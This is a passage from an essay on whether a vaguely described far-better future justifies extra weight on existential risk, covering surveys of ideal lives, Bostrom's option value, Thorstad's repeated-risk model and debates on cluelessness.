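The wording of a question also affects the answers. *My hobby running deranged surveys*, a post and discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a similar case. More people said yes to a hypothetical treatment to halt ageing when the question also guaranteed their physical and mental health. Hornsey and colleagues did not specify whether respondents' friends and family would get the pill too, and some people may have turned down centuries of youth because they pictured spending them alone.

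The median ideal IQ was about 130, which the Association for Psychological Science describes as smart but not a genius. But IQ is a relative measure, and on the usual scale a score of 130 is higher than about 98% of people's, so wishing for it is ambitious, and not everyone can have it. The wish looks like the desire for distinction that Farrell thinks no utopia can satisfy.

### Differences between cultures

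Hornsey and colleagues expected people to want less in what they call holistic cultures, those most influenced by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. Their theory is that people in these cultures tend to think that good and bad come together, that no state lasts, and that a person is part of a wider network. As predicted, people in holistic cultures chose lower levels of the five personal goods, averaging about 74 compared with 80 elsewhere in the first study, and 72 compared with 78 in the second. People in the mainly Christian Philippines and mainly Muslim Indonesia chose some of the highest levels of all, so the difference is not simply between Asia and the rest of the world.

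The researchers also asked about nine qualities of society, including equality of opportunity, morality, freedom and the absence of crime. They found no reliable difference between holistic and other cultures in the average of all nine. This doesn't show that humanity agrees about the ideal society, because national averages in the second study ranged from 61 in South Korea to 82 in the Philippines, and two people who choose the same number may want very different things. For example, the top of the scale for morality was "absolute morality in all things", and a devout Catholic and a committed Communist could both choose 90 with opposite laws in mind. The researchers add that people may find it harder to imagine perfection for a society than for themselves, in which case random error could be hiding a real difference between cultures.

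### Whether people want a glorious future

These findings may mean that most people would be happy with a comfortable world and have little interest in a glorious one. Few want unbroken happiness, about half would choose to live no longer than 120 even if they stayed young, and people were divided over the city of limitless wealth.

But people may also ask for little because they cannot imagine much more. Ninety years is only slightly longer than people in many countries already live, and Hornsey and colleagues showed participants a diagram of IQ scores whose highest label was 160. Bostrom's apes would likewise have described a better life in terms of what they knew, such as bananas. Both explanations predict answers close to present life, so we cannot tell from the answers alone which is right.

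In both studies, people who thought their household was richer than average chose somewhat higher personal ideals, which slightly favours the second explanation. If people want more once they have had more, today's answers will understate what our descendants would choose. The effect is small, though, and it may have another cause. For example, confident people may both earn more and ask for more.

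Even if people's wishes are modest, there is still a lot to protect. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives assumes lives of normal length, so his argument does not depend on anyone wanting to live for centuries. Modest wishes are a stronger objection to the ecstatic future in his *Letter from Utopia* than to a very long future of good, recognisable lives.

More time to think might change people's answers in either direction. In the studies behind *What could be?*, participants had to spend only three to seven minutes on their futures before they could move on. Yudkowsky came to like his shocking world as he worked on it, but other people might find new faults in a world the longer they considered it. What people read beforehand might also affect their answers. A reader of *The long term future an attitude survey* pointed out that its respondents had just read two texts in favour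 of protecting the long-term future, so their agreement might be temporary, and suggested comparing them with people who had read nothing.

Larger online samples would still miss the same kinds of people. About 41% of the participants in the first study by Hornsey and colleagues had a degree. People who are short of food are unlikely to spend much time on online questionnaires, and they might care less about whether a utopia sounds dull.

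## The argument for protecting a future nobody can describe

Neither the unappealing novels nor the modest survey answers refute Karnofsky's argument, because it does not depend on any particular picture of the good future. With the steps he leaves unstated filled in, it runs:

1. A future far better than the present is possible.
2. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, it has a real chance of reaching such a future.
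3. An existential catastrophe would end that chance for good.
4. Losing the chance would be a tragedy in its own right, on top of the harm to people alive at the time.
5. People alive now can make such a catastrophe less likely.
6. So we should give threats of existential catastrophe extra weight, beyond what the harm to people alive at the time would justify.

Parts of the argument need little defence. An existential catastrophe would, almost by definition, end the chance of a far better future. People can also clearly reduce some of the risks. For example, they built nuclear weapons and can dismantle them. Whether humanity would reach a far better future if it survived depends on how societies change, and history is a better guide to that than philosophy. The philosophical questions are whether such a future is possible and whether losing it would be a tragedy in its own right.

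The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes, asks us to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between the first two, but he thinks the difference between the last two is very much greater. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more, so anyone who counts only deaths must disagree with him. Parfit also counts the history that extinction would prevent. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

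This comparison depends only on the future being long. Karnofsky calls the loss a special kind of tragedy because the future could also be glorious, so he needs some reason to think it could be.

### Believing in what we cannot describe

Mathematicians are often confident that something exists while having no idea what it is like. In the game of Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect her own two opposite sides. A draw is impossible, so one of the players must be able to force a win. Around 1949 John Nash proved that the first player can. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy herself, as if she had moved second. (If the strategy called for a stone where she already had one, she could play anywhere else.) An extra stone never does any harm in Hex, so she would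 win too. The players cannot both win, so the second player has no such strategy and the first player must have one. The proof works for boards of any size with equal sides, but it doesn't show what the winning strategy is.

Nash could prove this because Hex has exact rules. Nobody has exact rules for what makes a life good, so the case for a far better future must rest on weaker evidence.

In *What is it like to be a bat?*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1974) considers experiences that we have good reason to believe exist but cannot imagine. Most bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their own shrieks, and no human sense works like that. Imagining ourselves hanging upside down in an attic all day shows us only what it would be like for us to behave like bats. Yet bats are mammals, and we have as much reason to think they have experiences as to think mice or whales do. Nagel points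 out that intelligent Martians might be equally unable to imagine being human, and they would be wrong to conclude that being human is not like anything in particular. Some mathematical facts were also once beyond everyone's understanding. Nagel remarks that transfinite numbers, which measure the sizes of infinite collections, would have existed even if the Black Death had wiped out humanity before Georg Cantor discovered them.

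So experiences can exist that we cannot imagine. But Nagel's argument does not show how good those experiences are, and nobody knows whether a bat enjoys its life more than we enjoy ours.

Philosophers of religion have studied when failing to find something is evidence that it doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* gives the example of a doctor who drops a needle, looks at it and announces that it is free of bacteria. He would have seen none even if they were there, so his failure to see any is not evidence that the needle is clean. Skeptical theists reason the same way about a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire. We cannot think of any good that would justify God in allowing its suffering, but perhaps we could not recognise such a good if there were one. The philosopher Michael Bergmann adds that we have no good reason to think the goods we know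 of are representative of all possible goods.

This supports Karnofsky up to a point. If our experience is a poor sample of what can be good, our failure to describe a glorious future is little evidence about whether one is possible. But Bergmann makes the same claim about evils. The future could contain horrors as far beyond our experience as any glory and equally hard to describe, so our ignorance allows us to hope for a good outcome but gives us no reason to expect one.

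Knowing something about how an outcome will come about could be a reason to expect it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he does not know. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn, but he confidently predicts that they will arrive, because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. For similar reasons, he expects the chess champion Garry Kasparov to beat a lesser grandmaster, although he cannot guess Kasparov's moves.

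Unlike the friend, humanity has no agreed destination yet, and even people who sincerely want the best possible future might not recognise it if they saw it.

### How far life's best moments can take us

Carlsmith gives a more direct reason to think that a far better future is possible. He starts from peak experiences, moments of love, joy or beauty when people feel more awake than usual and realise that life can be much better than they had thought. Such a moment proves that life can be at least that good, because somebody has lived it. Carlsmith thinks we underrate this evidence because we cannot properly remember these moments afterwards.

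He thinks that whatever happens in the brain during a peak experience is a move in some direction we care about, and that brains, or similar physical systems, could go much further in that direction. He thinks the same reasoning applies to relationships and communities. He does not treat peak experiences as glimpses of another world, and his argument does not depend on the necessary technology being close.

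The human brain is far from the physical limits on size, power and speed. By Carlsmith's figures, it has about 100 billion neurons and runs on 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb uses. Its signals travel at most a few hundred metres per second, about a millionth of the speed of light. Small changes in brain chemistry make a dramatic difference to how life feels, and changes in the number and arrangement of brain cells account for the differences between the minds of ants, mice, monkeys and humans. Carlsmith infers that a long and careful effort to explore other kinds of mind would probably find much better experiences than anyone has had.

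His starting point is secure, but it covers only moments. A climber's joy at the summit may last ten minutes and depend on days of effort, so it does not prove that a whole life could be like that. Still, life could improve a good deal without any new kind of mind. Someone who has an hour of such joy once a year might have one every month instead, and most people would probably call that a much better life.

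Claims about experiences beyond the best human ones are more speculative. The physical figures show that larger and faster minds are possible, but such minds would not necessarily be happier. Nagel's warning about bats also applies here, that any extrapolation from our own experience to a very different creature's must be "incompletable" and leaves us with only a schematic idea of what its life is like. Bostrom has given the most detailed defence of the claim that a posthuman condition would be better than the human one. Vaccari (2019) rejects that claim in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*

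Carlsmith thinks that if his extrapolation fails, the most likely reason is that human values are small, even though the range of possible minds is vast. Perhaps the things people care about, such as friendship, good work and children who do well, are already worth nearly as much in the luckiest lives as they could ever be. In that case, a much greater mind could feel far more, but the extra feeling would matter little by our standards, just as someone who loves a good dinner has no use for one a thousand times larger.

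He expects instead that if we really understood a utopia, we would recognise in it what we already love. Many people have had a smaller version of this experience when they became parents, or came to love a kind of music they used to ignore, and found that it mattered to them far more than they had expected. Our values can therefore include more than we realise, though nobody knows how much more. But the experience may also have changed people's values, in which case a new parent's delight is poor evidence of what she valued before.

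### An expected value with no descriptions in it

A person can act without first settling whether human values are small, because she can give each possibility a probability. Suppose she thinks that, if humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of a future worth 1, a 20% chance of one worth 10, and a 10% chance of one worth 1,000. A future worth 1 is about as good as the present throughout. The expected value of survival is

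(0.7 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.7 + 2 + 100 = 102.7.

If extinction is worth 0, cutting its probability by one percentage point gains 1.027, slightly more than the whole value of a future like the present.

She has not described any of the good futures. The one worth 1,000 might contain minds the size of planets or an enormous number of happy villages, and the calculation would be the same. People can therefore consider an undescribed future when setting priorities, if they can estimate roughly how good it might be and how likely it is.

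Unfortunately, about 97% of the answer comes from the 10% and the 1,000 together. The table shows how the answer changes when she changes one of her assumptions.

| Change in her assumptions | Expected value of survival |
|---|---|
| No change | 102.7 |
| The ordinary future is worth 2 instead of 1 | 103.4 |
| The best future has a 1% chance, and the ordinary one 79% | 12.79 |
| The best future is worth 100 instead of 1,000 | 12.7 |
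| The best future is worth only 10 | 3.7 |

The ordinary future, which she knows most about, hardly affects the result. If human values are small and the best future is worth only 10, the same cut in risk gains 0.037, about one twenty-eighth as much as before. That change could easily move existential risk from first priority to well below malaria. Her calculation also leaves out futures worse than extinction, and some philosophers doubt that such speculative figures should guide anyone.

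The calculation also shows how far a vague vision can be from a prediction. On her own figures, the most likely future is about as good as the present. She protects humanity mainly for the sake of an outcome that she thinks has a 10% chance of happening. This isn't irrational in itself, since people buy fire insurance for houses that will probably never burn down. But insurers can estimate the chance of a fire from records of past fires, and she has no comparable records to support her 10%.

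### Keeping our options alive

In his second argument, Bostrom says we may not know what would count as a big win for humanity, and may not even be able to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he argues, we should preserve and ideally improve our ability to recognise value and to steer the future towards it. This has option value because it keeps choices open until we know better what to choose.

To see how option value works, suppose civilisation can be organised in one of two ways for the rest of time, one worth 100 and the other worth 0, and we cannot yet tell which is which. If we choose now, the expected value is 50. If we wait until our descendants can pick the right one 90% of the time, it is 90. Waiting would then be worthwhile as long as the risk of extinction in the meantime was below about 44%. But if our descendants are no better at choosing than we are, waiting gains nothing, and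 if they have come to prefer the worthless society, the result will be disastrous.

Survival is therefore only part of what Bostrom wants. He hopes humanity will reach a state that meets four conditions:

- People have far greater intelligence and knowledge, and sounder judgement, than we have now.
- They are far better at solving problems that require the whole world to cooperate.
- They have far more powerful technology and far greater physical resources.
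- Their values have not been corrupted on the way there, and have improved if possible.

Cooperation and technology give humanity more options. Countries that cannot trust one another may be stuck in an arms race that none of them wants, and a world without vaccines cannot choose to end smallpox. Knowledge and judgement help people predict where each option leads and understand how it would affect what they value. Good values make people want to choose well, and a civilisation that had everything else would be very efficient at bringing about a bad future.

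Bostrom's conditions are similar to what Yudkowsky needed to know about his friend, who could drive, knew the city and wanted to get to the airport. If humanity met those conditions, we could trust it to reach a good future without knowing the route.

Bostrom warns that the quickest way to become one may not be the safest. Suppose scientists discovered an immensely destructive weapon that almost anyone could make and nobody could defend against. If this happened before the world had learned to cooperate, civilisation could not last, because in a large enough population somebody would use the weapon. Nuclear weapons might have been like this, but luckily they need material that is rare and expensive to make. Yet a system of cooperation strong enough to watch everyone in the world could become a permanent tyranny. Karnofsky similarly says that increasing humanity's knowledge and power has "a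 lot of upside (as well as downside)".

Bostrom takes uncertainty about values so seriously that he would ideally like humanity to have the means to end its own existence, in case people decide after long and careful deliberation that a quick end is better than carrying on. He thinks that decision is fairly unlikely, and that having the means would be good only if people were already wise enough not to use them by mistake.

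He also argues that doubts about value can be a reason for caution. Suppose an event would reduce biodiversity without affecting humans or any other beings that matter morally. If we are unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake, but sure that losing it would do no good, we have a reason to prevent the event. By the same reasoning, people have a reason to protect a future that might be glorious, but only if they are sure that losing it would do no good. Someone who fears that the future will contain more suffering than happiness is not sure of that.

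The option argument assumes less than the calculation with the 10% and the 1,000, because it does not require us to say in advance which futures are good. We still have to guess how good the best of them might be, since the option to choose between two mediocre futures is not worth much. The condition about values is also hard to check, because people whose values had been corrupted would presumably be happy with the result.

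MacAskill's later idea of viatopia is related to this argument. Forethought uses the word for an intermediate stage from which society is heading towards a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future will be. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one. MacAskill suggests that in viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, many futures would still be open, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He emphasizes variety in moral views more than Bostrom does. Such variety might help with corrupted values, since people are often quicker to notice their opponents' moral failings than their own.

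### Humanity as a shared project

Both the calculation and the option argument assume that we can, at least in principle, compare whole futures and say which is better. In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a response to Parfit's work, the philosopher Robert Adams (1989) finds this very questionable when the futures contain entirely different people, in vastly different numbers and very different conditions. He would rather base our concern for the future on a commitment to "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects" that human beings generally share.

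The project includes the hope for a more just, rewarding and peaceful society, the pursuit of science and philosophy, the arts, and the variety of particular cultural traditions. Adams also includes our interest in our children's and grandchildren's lives, and our hope that they will be able to take the same interest in their own. He judges policies by whether they are likely to help or harm this set of projects. In his view, we owe it some loyalty, and even visitors from another planet would owe it respect if they understood it.

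Bostrom cites Adams to show that one need not be a utilitarian to care about existential risk. We would have strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that ended the human project, or drastically reduced its scope, whether or not the future would be glorious. A physicist can be devoted to physics without knowing what the final theory will be, or even whether there is one, and would still think it terrible if everyone stopped looking.

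Adams also cares about how the future connects with the past. He thinks the shape of human history matters, as the shape of a person's life does, beyond the quality of its separate moments. If humanity died out and an equally happy but unrelated species replaced it, total happiness might be unchanged, but the human project would be over. He would presumably also have doubts about descendants who lived in bliss but had lost all interest in science, art and one another. Carlsmith hopes we would recognise a utopia as ours, and for Adams, a future without that connection would lack something important.

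In the same article Adams remarks that our intuitions about changes are much clearer than our intuitions about states of affairs considered apart from how people reached them. He is discussing a puzzle about population size, but the remark may help explain why utopias put readers off. A novel like *Walden Two* presents a finished society, and most readers have no idea how they would feel about it if they had helped build it. The remark also fits Karnofsky's view that people should judge each improvement as it comes.

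Adams does not explain how to weigh loyalty to a project against the claims of people who are hungry now, so his view supports giving extra weight to existential catastrophe but leaves the amount unspecified. He thinks caring about the project is not morally optional, but leaves the argument for that to another occasion. He mentions that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett is committed to much the same "great adventure" without regarding it as a moral obligation. If Bennett is right, someone who does not care about the adventure is not making a moral mistake.

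Bostrom lists other grounds that do not depend on adding up happiness. Catastrophe would frustrate many people's strongest preferences. We may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and many religious believers would think it wrong to destroy God's creation. He accepts that these views may imply very different levels of priority for the problem. James Lenman, a philosopher he cites, argues that it hardly matters when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon.

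### A task for a wiser species

Carlsmith accepts that attempts to design and build a perfect society have gone badly, sometimes horrifically. He thinks we should not spend much time now working out in detail what utopia looks like, and should leave that to a species much wiser and safer than we are. In his view, our task is to protect the possibility of utopia, which means getting on with life and work in the present.

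He still wants people to have a basic picture of what is at stake. If a profoundly good future is possible, people should take that into account as they would any other important fact about their situation. He also thinks this possibility affects what they can hope for. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, Ord says a vision of a "wonderful and vast future" inspires him to think more carefully about the risks. That is evidence about what motivates him, but the future could still turn out to be ordinary.

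Leaving the design of the ideal society to our descendants lets people who disagree about it work together today. A socialist and a libertarian can both try to prevent a nuclear war. But we cannot postpone every judgement about the good society. If a government proposed to watch everyone to stop anyone from building a terrible weapon, the plan might save or destroy humanity's chance of a good future, and the people alive at the time would have to decide which.

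## Doubts about the expected value of an undescribed future

The woman who valued humanity's survival at 102.7 did not consider any future worse than extinction. Suppose she now thinks there is a 10% chance of a terrible future, as bad as the best one is good, and takes that probability from the ordinary future. She then gives a 60% chance to a future worth 1, 20% to one worth 10, 10% to one worth 1,000, and 10% to one worth −1,000. The expected value of survival is

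(0.6 × 1) + (0.2 × 10) + (0.1 × 1,000) + (0.1 × −1,000) = 0.6 + 2 + 100 − 100 = 2.6.

The two extreme futures cancel out, so cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point now raises expected value by 0.026, about a fortieth of the earlier gain.

Her answer is also very unstable. If she moves another 0.3 percentage points of probability from the ordinary future to the terrible one, the expected value drops below zero, and extinction looks better than survival. In *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, Siebe Rozendal (2019) calls an expected value fragile when new information could easily reverse its sign. A change in values can reverse the sign too. Someone who accepted all her probabilities but gave suffering twice the weight of happiness might value the terrible future at −2,000, which would make survival worth −97.4.

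### Why human control may not be enough

Many people who worry about terrible futures imagine ones in which humans have lost control. Brian Tomasik (2017), who writes about how to reduce suffering, guesses that a utopia is unlikely even if human values of some sort stay in control. He admits that he has not thought about the topic in great depth and that much depends on what counts as a utopia.

He points out that people's ideals conflict. Yudkowsky had suggested that some disagreements about the future may be like disagreements about pizza toppings, where each person can choose for themselves. But a nature lover might want to create a simulated world where animals hunt and eat each other. If those animals can suffer, other people will want to stop him. Karnofsky's waiting room, with a separate world behind each door, does not resolve this conflict, because people who oppose suffering will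 oppose it in all of the worlds.

Tomasik also doubts that abundance would bring peace. Middle-class people in rich countries have enough to eat, but they still bully, envy and insult one another. Some desires also have no limit. A utilitarian who wants to turn as much matter as possible into happy minds will never have enough matter, and a selfish person could make endless copies of himself. The greediest would multiply until resources were scarce again unless a government stopped them, and some people would consider such a government dystopian.

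He adds that selfish or authoritarian groups also want to control the future, and that evolutionary pressures could slowly change a society's values into ones we would reject even after careful thought. But he doubts mainly because nothing in history has lived up to its ideal. Before democracy, people might have expected that rulers who answered to the public could not be tyrants. In practice, money buys influence and many voters are badly informed.

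Most of these are reasons to expect a flawed future rather than one worse than extinction. They should lower the 10% chance the woman gives the best future, but they do little to support the 10% chance she gives the terrible one. The exception is Tomasik's prediction that an advanced civilisation would run huge numbers of simple computer processes that suffer. If he is right, a society could seem pleasant to its citizens and still contain more misery than happiness, but it is controversial whether such processes can suffer.

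The historical argument is weaker than it looks. In 1700 no society had ever kept nearly all its children alive, and many now do. Tomasik himself thinks democracy is plausibly better than the alternatives. He allows that humanity might reach a compromise that most camps would at least not find atrocious, although he expects the powerful to have far too much say in it and doubts that it would last. A utopia in Karnofsky's sense need not be perfect, and a flawed compromise like that could still be worth ten times as much as the present.

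Rozendal has a better reply for people unsure whether survival is good. Whatever makes extinction less likely usually makes smaller catastrophes less likely too, and he argues that those would harm the long-term future. Suppose that, of every 100 nuclear wars a treaty prevents, only one would have killed everyone. Each of the other 99 would have moved one percentage point of probability from the best future to the terrible one, because frightened survivors are more willing to obey a tyrant. On the woman's figures, preventing the one extinction gains 2.6, and preventing the other 99 wars gains 20 each, or 1,980 in total. The treaty is then well worth having even if preventing the extinction loses 2.6 instead of gaining it. This argument depends on disasters making societies worse, and some have led to reform instead.

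### Who would use the option to change course?

Bostrom's argument from option value is another response to the fear of a bad future. If things go wrong, our descendants can change course. If that fails, as MacAskill once put it, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct".

Rozendal replies that people need both the ability and the motivation to use this option. The subjects of a permanent tyranny would want to change course but could not, and their rulers could but would not want to. People with both would be wise, powerful and united, and such a civilisation would probably not be heading for disaster in the first place. He credits this last point to Brauner and Grosse-Holz.

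Suppose there is an even chance that our descendants will be wise and united. If they are, there is a 2% chance that their future will turn out terrible, worth −1,000, unless they stop it. If they are not, the chance is 30%, and nobody will stop it. The expected loss from terrible futures is

(0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000) + (0.5 × 0.30 × 1,000) = 10 + 150 = 160.

The option to stop removes only the 10. Distance could make that option even harder to use. Once people have settled around many stars, messages between settlements take years, and no government can easily call off the whole project. Survival also leaves open the danger that a small group could use the power to end humanity when the future was going very well.

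So option value gives little protection against the worst futures. But it can still help people reach the best ones, since wise descendants may have to choose between a comfortable civilisation and a splendid one. In the earlier example of two ways to organise civilisation, choosing now was worth 50 and leaving the choice to wise descendants was worth 90. If our descendants have only an even chance of being wise, and otherwise pick at random, waiting is worth 70. If unwise descendants would always pick the worthless society, waiting is worth 45, slightly less than choosing now. Bostrom's argument therefore depends heavily on his condition about uncorrupted values.

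### Thorstad's model of repeated risk

The woman's calculation treats survival as something that humanity achieves once. David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses a model, developed from one of Ord's, in which humanity has to survive again every century. Each century of human existence is worth the same amount, v. The risk of extinction in each century is also the same, r, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the future is worth

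v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only 0.8v/0.2 = 4v, where v is the value of one century. If the risk is 0.1% per century, it is worth 999v.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives the century, the total value is 5v, made up of v for this century and 4v for the future after it. The expected value therefore rises from 0.80 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. In general, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f adds fv. Even removing all of it adds only v, because later centuries still carry the same risk as before.

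The gain does not depend on r. Humanity has a longer expected future to save at a risk of 2% than at 20%, but a tenth of the risk is then only 0.2 percentage points, and these two effects cancel. Removing one full percentage point instead is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. In this model, a higher risk makes each percentage point of reduction less valuable, although people often cite high risk as a reason to prioritize existential risk.

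A tenth of a century of life for all humanity is still worth a great deal, and Thorstad accepts that some measures may be cheap enough that their benefits to people alive today justify them. But the value is no longer astronomical. Reducing the risk by a trillionth gains only a trillionth of a century, which might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

If no century is much better than ours, a vision of the future must include lasting safety. Gradual progress against risk does not achieve this unless the risk eventually becomes very low. Thorstad calculates that permanently cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% gains only five-ninths of v, the value of one century. Over very long periods, even tiny risks add up. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a one-in-100,000 risk every thousand years, which leaves humanity only about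 a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years. Humanity would still have an expected future of about 100 million years, which is enough for most purposes.

### If risk falls or life improves

The main reply to Thorstad is that risk may be high now and much lower later. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations become able to destroy themselves before they are wise enough not to, and that those that survive this "time of perils" are relatively safe afterwards. The table gives Thorstad's figures for cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% if the risk stays at 20% for a while and then drops permanently.

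| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

(In the penultimate draft, the running text gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula gives 16.)

Safety has to begin soon, as well as last a long time. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this danger for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should spend heavily on staying alive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she should enjoy the time she has.

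Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. He finds the usual explanations too weak to support a drop from 20% to 0.1%, which is a 200-fold reduction. If all nations acted as one, they would care about everyone's safety and not only their own citizens'. But some countries contain more than 5% of the world's people, so for them unity would make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at only one in 10,000 this century, compared with a total existential risk of one in six, and an engineered disease could travel between planets with the settlers.

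Thorstad takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that societies spend more on safety as they get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. He objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while most people who fear extinction this century blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend their money optimally. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks.

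However, the woman does not need to be confident that risk will fall. If she gives a 1% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.01% per century, and otherwise expects the risk to stay at 20%, the same cut is worth about 1.7v, seventeen times as much as in Thorstad's simplest model. At a 10% chance, it is worth about 16v. Nick Beckstead, quoted in *Extinction risk and longtermism*, thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Humans have also survived more than 2,000 centuries, which would have been practically impossible if the risk had always been 20%. If the risk is that high now, it must have been lower in the past, though this does not show that it will fall.

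The other reply is that future centuries may be better than ours. Thorstad considers steady growth, in which the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The cut from 20% to 18% then gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut gains 4.5v. With a risk of 0.2% per century, a cut of one tenth would gain 49,950v under the same rapid growth, so the high risk still keeps the value of the cut down.

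A sudden improvement makes more difference. Suppose the risk stays at 20% per century forever, but every century after this one is worth 1,000v. Surviving this century is then worth 4,001v, and the same cut in risk adds about 80v. If the improvement takes ten centuries to arrive, the cut adds about 11v, and if it takes fifty, it adds about 0.1v again. A future that becomes good enough soon enough can therefore be worth protecting even if it never becomes safe. But that future would probably end within a few centuries, which is not the kind of future Karnofsky has in mind.

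### Cluelessness and unawareness

These calculations assume that people can give each kind of future at least a rough value and probability. Some philosophers think this is impossible. A doctor who saves a child's life also affects whom that child will marry, and so which people will be born for centuries afterwards. Those later effects may matter far more than the child's life, and nobody can predict them. Philosophers call a person clueless if she cannot tell which of two actions has better consequences overall. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2020), Andreas Mogensen argues that many of effective altruists' priorities are hard to reconcile with how little we know about such effects.

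In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) adds that we do not even know what the possibilities are. A card player does not know which card comes next but knows every card in the pack. For the far future, we have only coarse hypotheses such as "humanity survives", each covering an enormous range of worlds, and a remainder containing everything we have not thought of. The possibilities we do think of may also be a biased sample, because we tend to notice ideas that interest us or that our friends discuss.

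DiGiovanni therefore replaces a single expected value with a set of them, one for each reasonable way of filling in the details. He says one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher in every case. Suppose the woman thinks any probability from 5% to 15% is reasonable for the terrible future, and adjusts the ordinary future to match. The expected value of survival then ranges from 52.65 at 5% to −47.45 at 15%. Reducing the risk of extinction is good in the first case and bad in the second, so by his rule she cannot say that it is better than doing nothing.

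She might reply that the effects she has not thought of are as likely to be good as bad, and so cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that they would stop cancelling once she discovered one, because a new danger should change her view of what else she may have missed by an unclear amount. He concludes in *Cluelessness* (2026) that we have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer any action to any other. This applies to buying malaria nets as much as to preventing nuclear war, if we judge both by all their consequences. He thinks we can still have other reasons to act, such as compassion and honesty.

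Greaves and MacAskill, whom DiGiovanni quotes, do not think any plausible amount of imprecision would undermine the case for prioritising the long-term future. Other people have questioned DiGiovanni's rule. The Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for replies in August 2026, and *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition* (Will Aldred and Toby Tremlett, 2026) reports that it attracted 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, saw promise in the best essays but did not significantly change their minds.

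Elliott Thornley won with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which argues that we can reject some actions even when we know very little. For example, suppose someone can choose a bet that pays 100 if a claim is true, a bet that pays 100 if it is false, or a certain 40. If she has no idea whether the claim is true, she cannot say that either bet is better than the 40. But if she tosses a coin to choose between the bets, her expected payment is 50 however likely the claim is, so she should not take the 40. Actions that can be rejected this way are harder to find in real life. Thornley proposed a test for them, then accepted a reader's objection that the test does not work. Clifton adds that an action can be the best on one reasonable set of probabilities and terrible on another.

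Magnus Vinding, in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that DiGiovanni's rule lets a single extreme set of probabilities block a conclusion that all the others support. He would prefer to treat justification as a matter of degree, for example by comparing the middles of the two ranges. The middle of the woman's range is 2.6, which slightly favours survival. But if she allows the probability of the terrible future to be as high as 16% instead of 15%, the middle falls to −2.4. This illustrates DiGiovanni's worry that the ends of the ranges are too vague to use. Vinding's method works better when one action is clearly better supported than another.

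Another proposal, which philosophers call bracketing, is to ignore the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. It gives people a reason to feed the hungry and to prevent a nuclear war that would kill people alive today. But if the far future is among the effects they ignore, they lose Karnofsky's reason for giving catastrophe extra weight. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, another entry, suggests that if DiGiovanni is right, we have no good reason to choose one action over another, so we may as well assume he is wrong. That would be a good argument if we had no other reasons to act, but DiGiovanni thinks compassion and honesty are such reasons.

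DiGiovanni's argument seems strongest against very coarse comparisons. "Humanity survives" is hard to rank against extinction because survival could mean almost anything. Ranking a free society above a permanent tyranny with the same people and wealth is much easier, since few reasonable ways of filling in the details would favour the tyranny. DiGiovanni would reply that even these descriptions leave out things that might reverse the ranking. Still, a slightly more detailed vision can make some comparisons much less arbitrary.

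### The least a vague vision must include

A vision can leave out how people will work, marry and spend their evenings. To support giving existential risk extra weight because of the far future, it needs at least the following:

- **A rough value:** the good future must be much better than the present, though we may not know in what way.
- **A limit on the worst outcomes:** something must make terrible futures much less likely than good ones, such as the power to remove bad rulers and to protect any being that can suffer.
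- **Lasting safety:** the risk of extinction must become very low within a few centuries and stay low, unless life improves so much and so soon that even a short future is worth protecting.
- **A link to the present:** people must have some reason to think that what they do now makes this future more likely, and that its side effects will not outweigh the benefit.

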